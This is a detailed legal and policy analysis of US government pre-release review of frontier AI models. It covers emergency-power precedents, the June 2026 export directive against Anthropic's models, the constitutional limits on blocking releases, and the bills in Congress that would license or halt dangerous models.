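The closest precedent for voluntary pre-release review is the NSA's review of research papers on cryptography. In 1978 the agency used patent law to impose secrecy on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but backed down within months after protests. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the NSA's top lawyer proposed that researchers send their papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could request changes but not require them. Some researchers took part, but the practice faded during the decade as the field grew and the NSA had no way to penalize those who ignored it.

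The government's legal limits on exporting strong encryption lasted longer. Stout cites them as a warning, along with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 plan for phones that would scramble calls but let the government listen in. Both are good examples of security rules getting in the way of useful products, but weaker examples of temporary controls becoming permanent, because the Clipper Chip failed within a few years and officials lifted most of the export limits in 2000. Still, AI controls that lasted as long as the export limits would cover many generations of models.

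India reversed its policy much faster. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told companies to get explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Investors and start-ups objected, and a minister quickly said the advice was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead. It had not yet built an office to handle applications, so no staff had jobs that depended on the rule.

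In American surveillance law, some temporary powers have become permanent and others have expired. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Those two lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the act passed, amid a dispute between Congress and Trump. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier.

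### How often do emergency powers last?

These cases are a poor guide to how often controls persist, because people remember income taxes that began in wartime and forget the many wartime rules that ended. Failed voluntary schemes are especially easy to miss, since they may leave no law or office behind. A better method is to take a complete list of temporary controls and check what happened to each one.

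Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 national emergencies that presidents had declared since 1977 under the main law on economic sanctions. In January 2024, 39 of them were still in force, and such emergencies often last nearly a decade. Until 2023, Congress had never tried to end one. Some of the 39 were too recent to have had much chance to end, so 39 out of 69 isn't the share that become permanent.

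Older emergencies give a clearer picture. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists each emergency and its status. Presidents declared 33 between 14 November 1979 and 14 September 2001, and the status of those 33 as of June 2026 was as follows.

| Outcome | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force | 9 | Iran (1979), weapons of mass destruction (1994), drug traffickers (1995) |
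| Ended, but another emergency took over the subject | 7 | The Taliban, chemical and biological weapons |
| Ended when Congress restored the export-control law | 4 | Export controls in 1983 and 1993 |
| Ended without a direct replacement | 12 | Nicaragua, South Africa, Panama, Haiti |
| Unclear | 1 | A second Iran emergency (1980) |

Just over a quarter of the emergencies have lasted at least 24 years, so permanence was not the usual outcome. Twenty-three ended, but in 11 of those the subject passed to another emergency or back to an ordinary law, so fewer really ended than the count suggests. Later presidents also declared new emergencies over some of the countries in the fourth row, including Nicaragua.

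The emergencies that ended for good mostly concerned a particular government or conflict. Presidents dropped the Panama emergency after Manuel Noriega fell, and the South African one as apartheid ended. Those that remain more often concern dangers with no obvious end, such as terrorism and the spread of weapons. Renewal also seems to get little attention. Nobody appears to have ended or renewed the 1980 Iran emergency, and another, on Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late.

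Fixed review dates have worked better when somebody had to make the case for continuing. Texas has reviewed its state agencies on a regular cycle since the late 1970s, abolishing dozens but keeping most. Texas agencies and sanctions are too unlike an AI review for their rates to apply. But the pattern in the emergencies is worrying for AI, because models that are good at hacking are the kind of danger that doesn't end.

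### What if the danger is permanent too?

Few people object that aircraft inspections have continued long after the crashes that led to them. If AI models keep getting better at hacking, decades of review might also be a sensible response to a continuing danger. The Just Security article that favoured mandatory testing called the failure to require it the "main flaw" of Trump's order, and its author would presumably welcome the June arrangements becoming law.

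This is a good reply to the view that permanence is bad in itself, but it supports a permanent process much better than permanent restrictions. The danger from any particular model fades as defenders patch the flaws it can find and competitors release equally capable models, so a restriction on it gradually loses its purpose.

A review process can also come to cover more models without anyone deciding to expand it. If officials set the threshold at the level of Mythos and left it there, the process would cover a handful of models at first and most new models a few years later. The August framework reportedly refers to state-of-the-art models. That wording would avoid this because the state of the art advances, but the classified threshold might not advance with it.

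Export-control law offers a partial solution. Fergusson and colleagues explain that since 1969, Congress has told officials to consider whether a comparable product is available abroad before they restrict exports of an American one. A similar rule for AI could raise the threshold whenever models of a given ability became widely available. Officials would then have to show that a restriction still protected someone.

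### Have the June controls hardened?

Six months is a short time, and the secrecy of the framework hides some of the evidence. The public record up to early December 2026 is mixed.

| Possible sign of hardening | What happened | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions continue after the immediate problem | Lutnick lifted the export controls after 18 days, and GPT‑5.6 reached the public after 13 | No |
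| Officials keep the power in reserve | Lutnick can restore the licence requirement and has set no criteria for doing so | Yes |
| Officials go on choosing early users | They reportedly still approved partner lists in mid-July | In July; unclear since |
| The subject widens | The order covers hacking, and the framework reportedly covers national security risks in general | Probably |
| New bodies appear | Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October | Yes |
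| The government uses force again | No public report of a second export-control directive against a model | No |
| A law makes approval compulsory | Congress has considered bills but passed none | No |

The quick end of the export controls is the best evidence against temporary controls becoming permanent. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called it a major change after "recurring flip-flopping". The White House also took only weeks to drop its September request to keep new models from British testers. Officials who change their minds this often don't seem to be following a plan for permanent control, but they could reimpose restrictions just as quickly, and developers have to prepare for that. In June, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported critics' view that the country was regulating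 frontier models through emergency intervention. If that continues, developers will always face the possibility of another intervention, even if each one is short.

The events look somewhat like Higgs's ratchet. Official control over releases rose sharply in June and fell back in July, but the framework, the reserve power over Anthropic's models and the new task force all remained. Cowen's objection also applies here. CAISI had been signing more testing agreements since 2024, and models were becoming more dangerous, so the government would probably have become more involved even without the June emergency. The agreements and testing might well have come anyway, but the approval of individual customers is harder to explain as part of that trend.

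The old cryptography scheme faded because researchers could ignore the NSA without consequences. AI developers don't know whether they can do the same, and few will risk it while officials hold an unexplained reserve power to pull a model. That power may therefore do more to keep the review going than the order that created the review.

The task force could provide an early test. When its 120 days run out in February, it will have to finish, ask for more time or propose a replacement.

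## Can the government lawfully block a release?

The legal basis for Lutnick's reserve power over Anthropic's models is uncertain. The government can ask a developer to delay a release, but it needs a statute to order a delay. Congress has never passed a law that licenses AI models, so officials have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

### Why an executive order is not enough

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but can't impose a new duty on private companies without authority from the Constitution or Congress. Just Security points out that Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute that would make its review compulsory. A developer could therefore skip the 30 days without breaking any law.

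An old, vaguely worded statute might not give the government the authority to block a release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it settles a question of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this rule, the major questions doctrine, to reject a climate plan that would have pushed power companies away from coal. In 2024, the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Licensing every frontier model would almost certainly be a major question. The government would have a better chance of defending a temporary order about one company's models, because that is a smaller step.

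CAISI can't block a release either. It belongs to NIST, whose founding law lets it develop standards and support voluntary commitments but not punish anyone for ignoring them. If CAISI found a model dangerous, another office would have to act under a different law.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad or to a foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's June letter. One is the Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

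The second ground is a poor fit for the letter, because the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its fear, but calls the worldwide reach "without precedent".

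It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might try to control: a model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers the developer needs to fix the problem. Some answers, such as working attack code, might also count, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular kinds of answer.

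Of the three, the government's authority is weakest over remote access. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown reports that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

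Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can extract some of the technology without seeing the weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working back from a finished program to its source code. That is also possible but laborious, and the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison may understate how well distillation works. But distillation still takes an enormous number of questions, so it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on a foreigner asking even one question.

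Rozenshtein called the legal basis "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the letter was public. Harvard Law Review, which had seen the letter, found the basis "novel and uncertain". The second assessment seems more accurate.

#### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

The Act gives Commerce no power to stop an American company from selling a model to an American in the United States. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that checked citizenship and residence could keep its domestic customers under a similar order, though many people would dislike showing a passport to use a chatbot. Its foreign staff would still lose access. Export controls would also give officials no way to keep a model from domestic criminals.

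#### How much must Commerce explain?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to consult the public before making a rule, and it lets courts overturn their decisions as arbitrary. The U.S. Code's export-control section, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts the Commerce Department from nearly all of this, with exceptions that mainly concern penalties. The National Academies noted that an earlier export law, from 1979, was the only major export-control statute to shield officials from this kind of court review.

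"Is informed" letters are also meant to be private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used them to restrict semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China. So Lutnick probably didn't have to publish his reasons, though they would have helped other developers.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows what a company loses through that exemption. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the "supply chain risk" labels. The judge could examine the government's evidence, essentially a four-page memo, and found the decision arbitrary. A company challenging an export directive could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded the export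 statute, but it could not win simply by showing that their reasons were poor.

#### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes tools for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. The company has Canadian developers working in Canada, according to 凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the directive exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion asked the court to vacate the directive and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

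Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, and there is no public report of a ruling. The withdrawal lets the government argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) records that the government made this argument in a legal dispute over computer files for 3D-printed guns, after the State Department stopped regulating their export. Legion would have a fair answer, because courts are wary of dismissing a case when the defendant could start again, and Lutnick expressly kept that option.

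### Three other powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of private ones, stop people hoarding scarce materials and demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it, and nobody challenged that order in court before Trump revoked it. The Act might let the government require companies to hand over test results. But Mark and Scher doubt that it could stop a release, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of things the country needs. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to compel supply, by forcing Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions on military use.

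The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses the act to ban some cloud services for Russia, so it covers remote access more naturally than export controls do. But it doesn't cover a sale between two Americans, and Congress has barred its use against "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argued that this exception protects Fable. If a court agreed, the act would be of little use against models that mainly produce text.

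Procurement law gives the government the most freedom, but only over what it and its contractors use. Officials could refuse to buy any model that had skipped the review. The developer could still sell to everyone else, though the risk of losing federal customers might persuade it to submit to the review.

Two courts have now disagreed about how far this power goes, under different statutes. The California judge accepted that the Defense Department could choose its suppliers, but not that it could bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a narrower exclusion by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority read a 2018 supply-chain law to cover anyone who "manipulates" how a product works, whatever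 the motive. The majority found that Anthropic does this when it shapes Claude's behaviour in training each new version.

Every AI developer does the same, so the majority's reading could apply to any of them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's demands, arguing that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That concern is reasonable for a weapon system, but it has much less to do with whether the public should be able to use the same model.

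### Is a model a form of speech?

Even a clear statute would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The closest precedent is about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, because programmers use source code to share ideas with one another. The panel did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. It also objected that the licensing rules set no firm time limit and barred judicial review. The opinion is influential, but it is not binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place.

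Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. They expect courts to protect the text a model produces, both as the user's speech and because people have a right to receive information. They still advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. This advice is somewhat more credible because both work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI, and they wrote the paper to help lawmakers design restrictions that would survive in court.

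The opposing view is that a model is a product, and the government may regulate what products do. Courts have often taken this view of software. They have upheld limits on programs that break copy protection, software that gives trading advice and files for making untraceable guns, sometimes while accepting that code can be speech. This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model because its main function is to produce language, so a rule about what it does may also restrict what people can read.

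The answer may depend on which danger officials are testing for. A court could easily treat a limit on a model's ability to break into a company's network as a limit on conduct, because the harm comes from the break-in. But when a model explains how to make a pathogen, the harm comes from the content of the explanation. Courts apply their strictest test to rules based on content, which must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The government can sometimes pass this test, as it did in 2010, when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to settle disputes. Still, the executive order's focus on hacking puts it on safer legal ground than a framework that covers national security risks in general.

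### The *Freedman* conditions

If releasing a model is speech, requiring permission first is a prior restraint, which American courts accept less readily than punishment afterwards. An outright ban on publishing is nearly impossible to defend. The government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and lost because it could not show that serious harm was certain enough. Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes with proper safeguards.

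Those safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the censor bears the burden of proof there, and that the court must rule promptly.

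| Condition | The 30-day arrangement | The June directive |
|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed period | Partly met: up to 30 days, with no rule for what follows | Not met: "until further notice" |
| Burden on the government | Not met: officials never have to prove their case to a court | Not met: Anthropic had to obtain a licence |
| Prompt court review | Not met: the order gives companies no rights they can enforce | Not met: the law excludes most review and sets no deadline for the rest |

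Thirty days may also be too long. In 1971 the Supreme Court read time limits into a law that let customs officers seize obscene pictures. Officials had 14 days to go to court, and the court had 60 more to decide. Reviewing a frontier model is harder than inspecting pictures, so a judge might allow officials longer, but probably only with a firm deadline.

These failures don't make the executive order unlawful, because it doesn't force anyone to wait. They would matter if Congress made the same review compulsory. Even then, the full *Freedman* safeguards might not apply, because a court could decide that the review was content-neutral. A careful legislator would include them anyway, since they would be little burden to a government with good evidence and would address much of what developers complained about in June.

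### When does a request become coercion?

Officials may ask a company to delay a product, argue with it and warn it of real dangers. The Supreme Court set a limit on such pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it disliked, thanked them for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done. The Court found this was censorship, even though the distributors were legally free to ignore the letters.

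In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court asked whether a reasonable person would take an official's words as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's power, the wording and tone, how the recipient understood the words, and any mention of consequences. The request to hold back GPT‑5.6 looks fairly coercive by that test, because Lutnick had just used export controls against OpenAI's main rival and he reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. But the wording of the request is unknown, and OpenAI was cooperating before the directive and never said publicly that anyone had threatened it.

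To rely on *Bantam Books*, OpenAI would also have to show that the release was speech. If a model is only a product, the company would have to argue instead that officials had used a threat to obtain something no statute lets them demand, and the law on that is much less settled.

A company might do better by showing that officials punished it for its opinions. The California judge found unlawful retaliation because the government's own statements showed that it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. The D.C. Circuit saw the facts differently, holding that the Defense Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. On that reasoning, a developer that quietly declined a "voluntary" review and then lost its federal contracts would struggle to win, because it would have lost them for refusing a test rather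 than for expressing an opinion.

Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the court to reconsider. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

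#### Why a developer might not sue

Anthropic sued the Defense Department in March but did not sue over the June directive, and the simplest explanation is time. The export controls lasted 18 days, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the supply-chain case, even on an expedited schedule. The court had also refused in April to suspend the supply-chain label while it considered the case, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". An emergency injunction against an export directive would have been at least as uncertain.

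A lawsuit could also have damaged talks with the only people who could restore the models quickly. While Legion was suing, Anthropic thanked the government for its efforts to resolve the matter. Anthropic later agreed to coordinate future launches with officials, according to Steptoe, a law firm. A court could not have required Anthropic to do this, but it was also unlikely to bring Fable 5 back by 1 July.

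Suing and losing would have been worse for the company than not suing, because a ruling for Commerce would have confirmed a power that is now in doubt. Winning might also have been awkward, because the company wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Customers have fewer of these worries, which may be why the only known challenge came from a customer. But a customer has never seen the government's evidence, and its case becomes harder to continue once the model is available again.

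## Which safeguards do the bills in Congress and other countries' systems offer?

Lawsuits are too slow to protect a developer whose model may be outdated within months, so the review's own rules would have to provide most of the protection against open-ended control. American merger and drug reviews are good guides to which rules work. In both, officials delay a commercial launch while they look for harm to the public, and both have had deadlines for decades.

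### Deadlines and the staff to meet them

A deadline achieves little by itself. American law has long required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new drug within 180 days, but around 1990 the agency typically took about two years and faced no consequences when it ran late. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying a fee with each application, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to act on 90% of urgent applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within 12 months, a target it later cut to ten. By the early 2000s, the typical approval time had roughly halved.

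Fees could work for AI too, because testing is cheap compared with delay. Suppose 60 testers and their computers cost $40 million a year and developers submit 20 covered models in that time. Each review then costs $2 million, less than the $3 million that one day of delay costs in the earlier illustration.

The drawback of fees is that the reviewer comes to depend on the companies it reviews. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's drug reviews, and critics complain that the agency treats companies as customers. An AI reviewer would depend on far fewer companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, so any one of them could seriously reduce the reviewer's budget by withdrawing. A fee that Congress sets in law, and that companies can't negotiate, would reduce the problem.

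Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect is plausible, though, and an AI tester who gets a strange result on day 28 of a 30-day review would face much the same pressure.

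### What happens when time runs out?

If the FDA misses a target, the drug stays off the market, whereas merging companies can complete their deal if neither reviewing agency acts within 30 days. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a deal worth more than about $130 million to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and then wait out that period.

Officials who need longer can extend the review once by sending a "second request" for documents. The companies then have to wait until they have supplied the documents, and usually another 30 days. The agencies do this for only about 2% of reported deals. If the agencies still object after that, they have to persuade a judge to stop the deal. This is a form of deemed clearance, in which a deal can go ahead if the government doesn't act in time.

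A legal waiting period doesn't always keep merger reviews short. Serious investigations commonly last about a year, because collecting the documents can take months and companies often promise to wait longer than the law requires, since they would rather negotiate than fight. An AI developer wanting to stay on good terms with officials would probably make similar promises, but it would know when its legal duty to wait had ended, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic knew in June.

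American drug law also once allowed deemed clearance. Until 1962, a new drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. Congress then abolished deemed clearance for drugs.

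Supporters of strict review can fairly cite this case, since a reviewer who had respected the spirit of the deadline would have let thalidomide through. But an official with worse judgement could use Kelsey's method to hold up a harmless model indefinitely. A law that treats a model as cleared once the deadline passes therefore has to define what counts as a complete submission and limit how often officials can restart the clock.

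Whether a model should be released when its review runs late depends mostly on how bad the worst case is. In the earlier illustration, a review avoided an expected loss of $50 million. Suppose testers finish 80% of reviews on time and need another 60 days for the rest. Releasing the late models unreviewed costs 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million per model on average. Waiting costs 0.2 × 60 days × $3 million a day, or $36 million, so releasing them at the deadline (deemed clearance) is the better rule. If the possible loss is ten times larger, releasing them costs $100 million per model on average, and waiting is better.

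It also matters whether anyone can undo the release. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 but was still able to sue to reverse the deal in 2020, though it lost. Officials could likewise act after a deemed clearance if the model ran on the developer's servers, but they could not undo the release once the model's weights were public. A sensible law might allow closed models to be released when the deadline passes but require explicit approval for open models above a high threshold of danger.

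### Reasons, appeals and statistics

Written reasons help other developers only if the government publishes them. The FDA explains each refusal to the company, but it kept most of these letters secret until 2025, so competitors had to guess what the agency wanted. Officials can also write reasons too vague to be useful, such as "national security risk". Requiring them to name the test, the result and the pass mark would make vague reasons harder to give.

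An appeal protects developers much more if it is fast and if the restriction ends when the government loses or does nothing. If officials can block a model and the developer has to sue, the model stays blocked during the case, so the government can delay its release by several months even with a weak argument. If officials have to sue instead, as in merger law, they have a reason to bring only cases they expect to win. Requiring officials to sue would also meet much of the *Freedman* standard for licensing speech.

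Judges may not be the best people to settle every dispute. A second technical team could check whether a jailbreak works, leaving the judge to decide whether the law allows officials to block a model because of it.

Publishing statistics takes little effort, and the merger agencies have reported the number of deals and second requests to Congress every year since the late 1970s. Averages are informative when there are thousands of deals a year, but with a dozen AI reviews they can obscure the case that matters. If 11 reviews take 20 days and one takes 110, the median is still 20 days. Listing each review with its length and outcome would be better.

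### Who should do the testing?

The bills differ most clearly on whether government staff or private organisations should test models. Private testers can hire faster, but the company whose model they test usually pays them. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis and gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments.

There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can make audits more truthful. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with several hundred industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund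 and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants cut their pollution. Testing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, but an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has the same incentive to report favorable results.

Anthropic's draft bill for Congress would only partly protect evaluators' independence from the laboratories whose models they test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a good score, but if the laboratory picks the evaluator, one that gives bad scores may not get the next contract. Random assignment from the register would fix this at little cost, though with few qualified evaluators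 the choice might not be very random.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, given how few laboratories there are, using government testers could be faster than building a private testing industry from nothing, and the testers could be more independent. They would be independent of developers, but they can still depend on politicians, as CAISI's informal reporting to the White House shows.

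### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power unless someone renews it. National emergencies show how easily renewal becomes routine when a president can do it alone by issuing a short notice.

The drug fee law has a stronger sunset clause. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates new targets with companies and hears from patient groups, which creates a regular chance to change what isn't working. Congress has renewed the law every time, partly because the FDA would otherwise lose many of its reviewers. The clause has improved the programme, but the programme has never been at serious risk of ending. An AI sunset clause may achieve no more than this once the government has hired its testers.

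Which provision of a bill expires can matter more than when it expires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a June draft that put a three-year limit on its federal override of state AI laws. Developers would have lost the override at expiry, which would have given them a reason to return and bargain.

An expiry date on each restriction would probably limit open-ended control more than an expiry date on the whole law. An order against a model could lapse after 30 days unless officials produced fresh evidence. Under that rule, Lutnick's directive, which applied "until further notice", would have ended in mid-July if he had done nothing. Officials might renew such orders automatically, so the law could also cap the number of renewals allowed without a court's consent.

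### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, lawmakers had put forward three detailed proposals, and Senate leaders were negotiating a fourth. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

In the table, "none described" means that no such rule appears in the sponsors' summaries or the main press accounts. The full text of a bill may contain one.

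| | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Senate negotiators' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | Training with over 10²⁶ operations, in the July version | Deployment, inside or outside the company | The most advanced capabilities |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | In dispute |
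| Who decides | New Commerce regulator | Commerce Secretary, for emergency orders | Commerce Secretary | The government; details undecided |
| Time limit | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Power to block | Yes, since release needs approval | Yes, in an emergency | Yes | Yes, but its extent is undecided |
| Appeal | None described | None described | "Due process", without details | Federal court |
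| Expiry | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Public reporting | None described | Developers publish safety frameworks | "Increased transparency", without details | None described |

All four would give the government power to stop a model. The public descriptions are much vaguer about how long it could use that power and how a developer could challenge it, which were the main complaints in June.

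#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced this bill on 3 December as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would formalise the administration's power but not necessarily its process, because a licensing law would at least have to specify who needs a licence and who grants it.

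In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for the law to require them everywhere. Monitors could watch for problems like the Hugging Face break-in as they happen, which an approval at release can't do.

Because developers would need approval, a slow regulator could stop releases without making a decision. A deadline after which a model counts as approved if the regulator hasn't decided would therefore matter more in this bill than in any of the others. But people who want no dangerous model released by default would think such a deadline weakened the bill.

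#### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of this bill, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, put more duties on bigger developers. It measured size by a company's spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to the section-by-section summary from Trahan's office, which can cover start-ups that a revenue threshold would miss. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and that the very largest would also have to hire licensed verifiers for ongoing assessments. Incident reports would be due within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

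The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* defines this as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It is doubtful that either of the June restrictions would have met that standard. According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 jailbreak had revealed minor flaws that were already known. GPT‑5.6's "Mythos-like" capability was a reason for concern, but hardly proof that any harm was imminent. People who thought officials overreacted in June will see this strictness as a strength, while those who thought the caution was justified will see it as a gap.

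The July bill also had an unusual safeguard against expansion. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the new office could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so officials could only narrow the bill's coverage. As algorithms improve, however, some models as dangerous as those covered would fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them under the law.

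Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would mostly have to follow its own published framework, which is a light burden but means a company could comply by promising very little.

#### The SAFE AI Act

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs' office promised strong oversight with due process, civil penalties and emergency authority for a "serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy is the only Republican behind the proposal. According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

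CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers go well beyond pre-release review. Measuring how fast capabilities are growing would also involve all the problems of comparing one model with the last.

The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, officials could halt a model without the standards and evaluators meant to guide them, much as Lutnick did in June. Congress could address this flaw by making early emergency orders expire quickly or requiring a court to confirm them.

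#### The Senate negotiations and other proposals

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. Klobuchar wants developers to test models with government experts, and Cruz wants a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call.

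This is the only one of the four for which public accounts describe a specific appeal, to a federal court. But it appears to require the company to sue. Unless the court had a deadline or the order lapsed while the case was pending, a developer would gain little more than Anthropic had in June.

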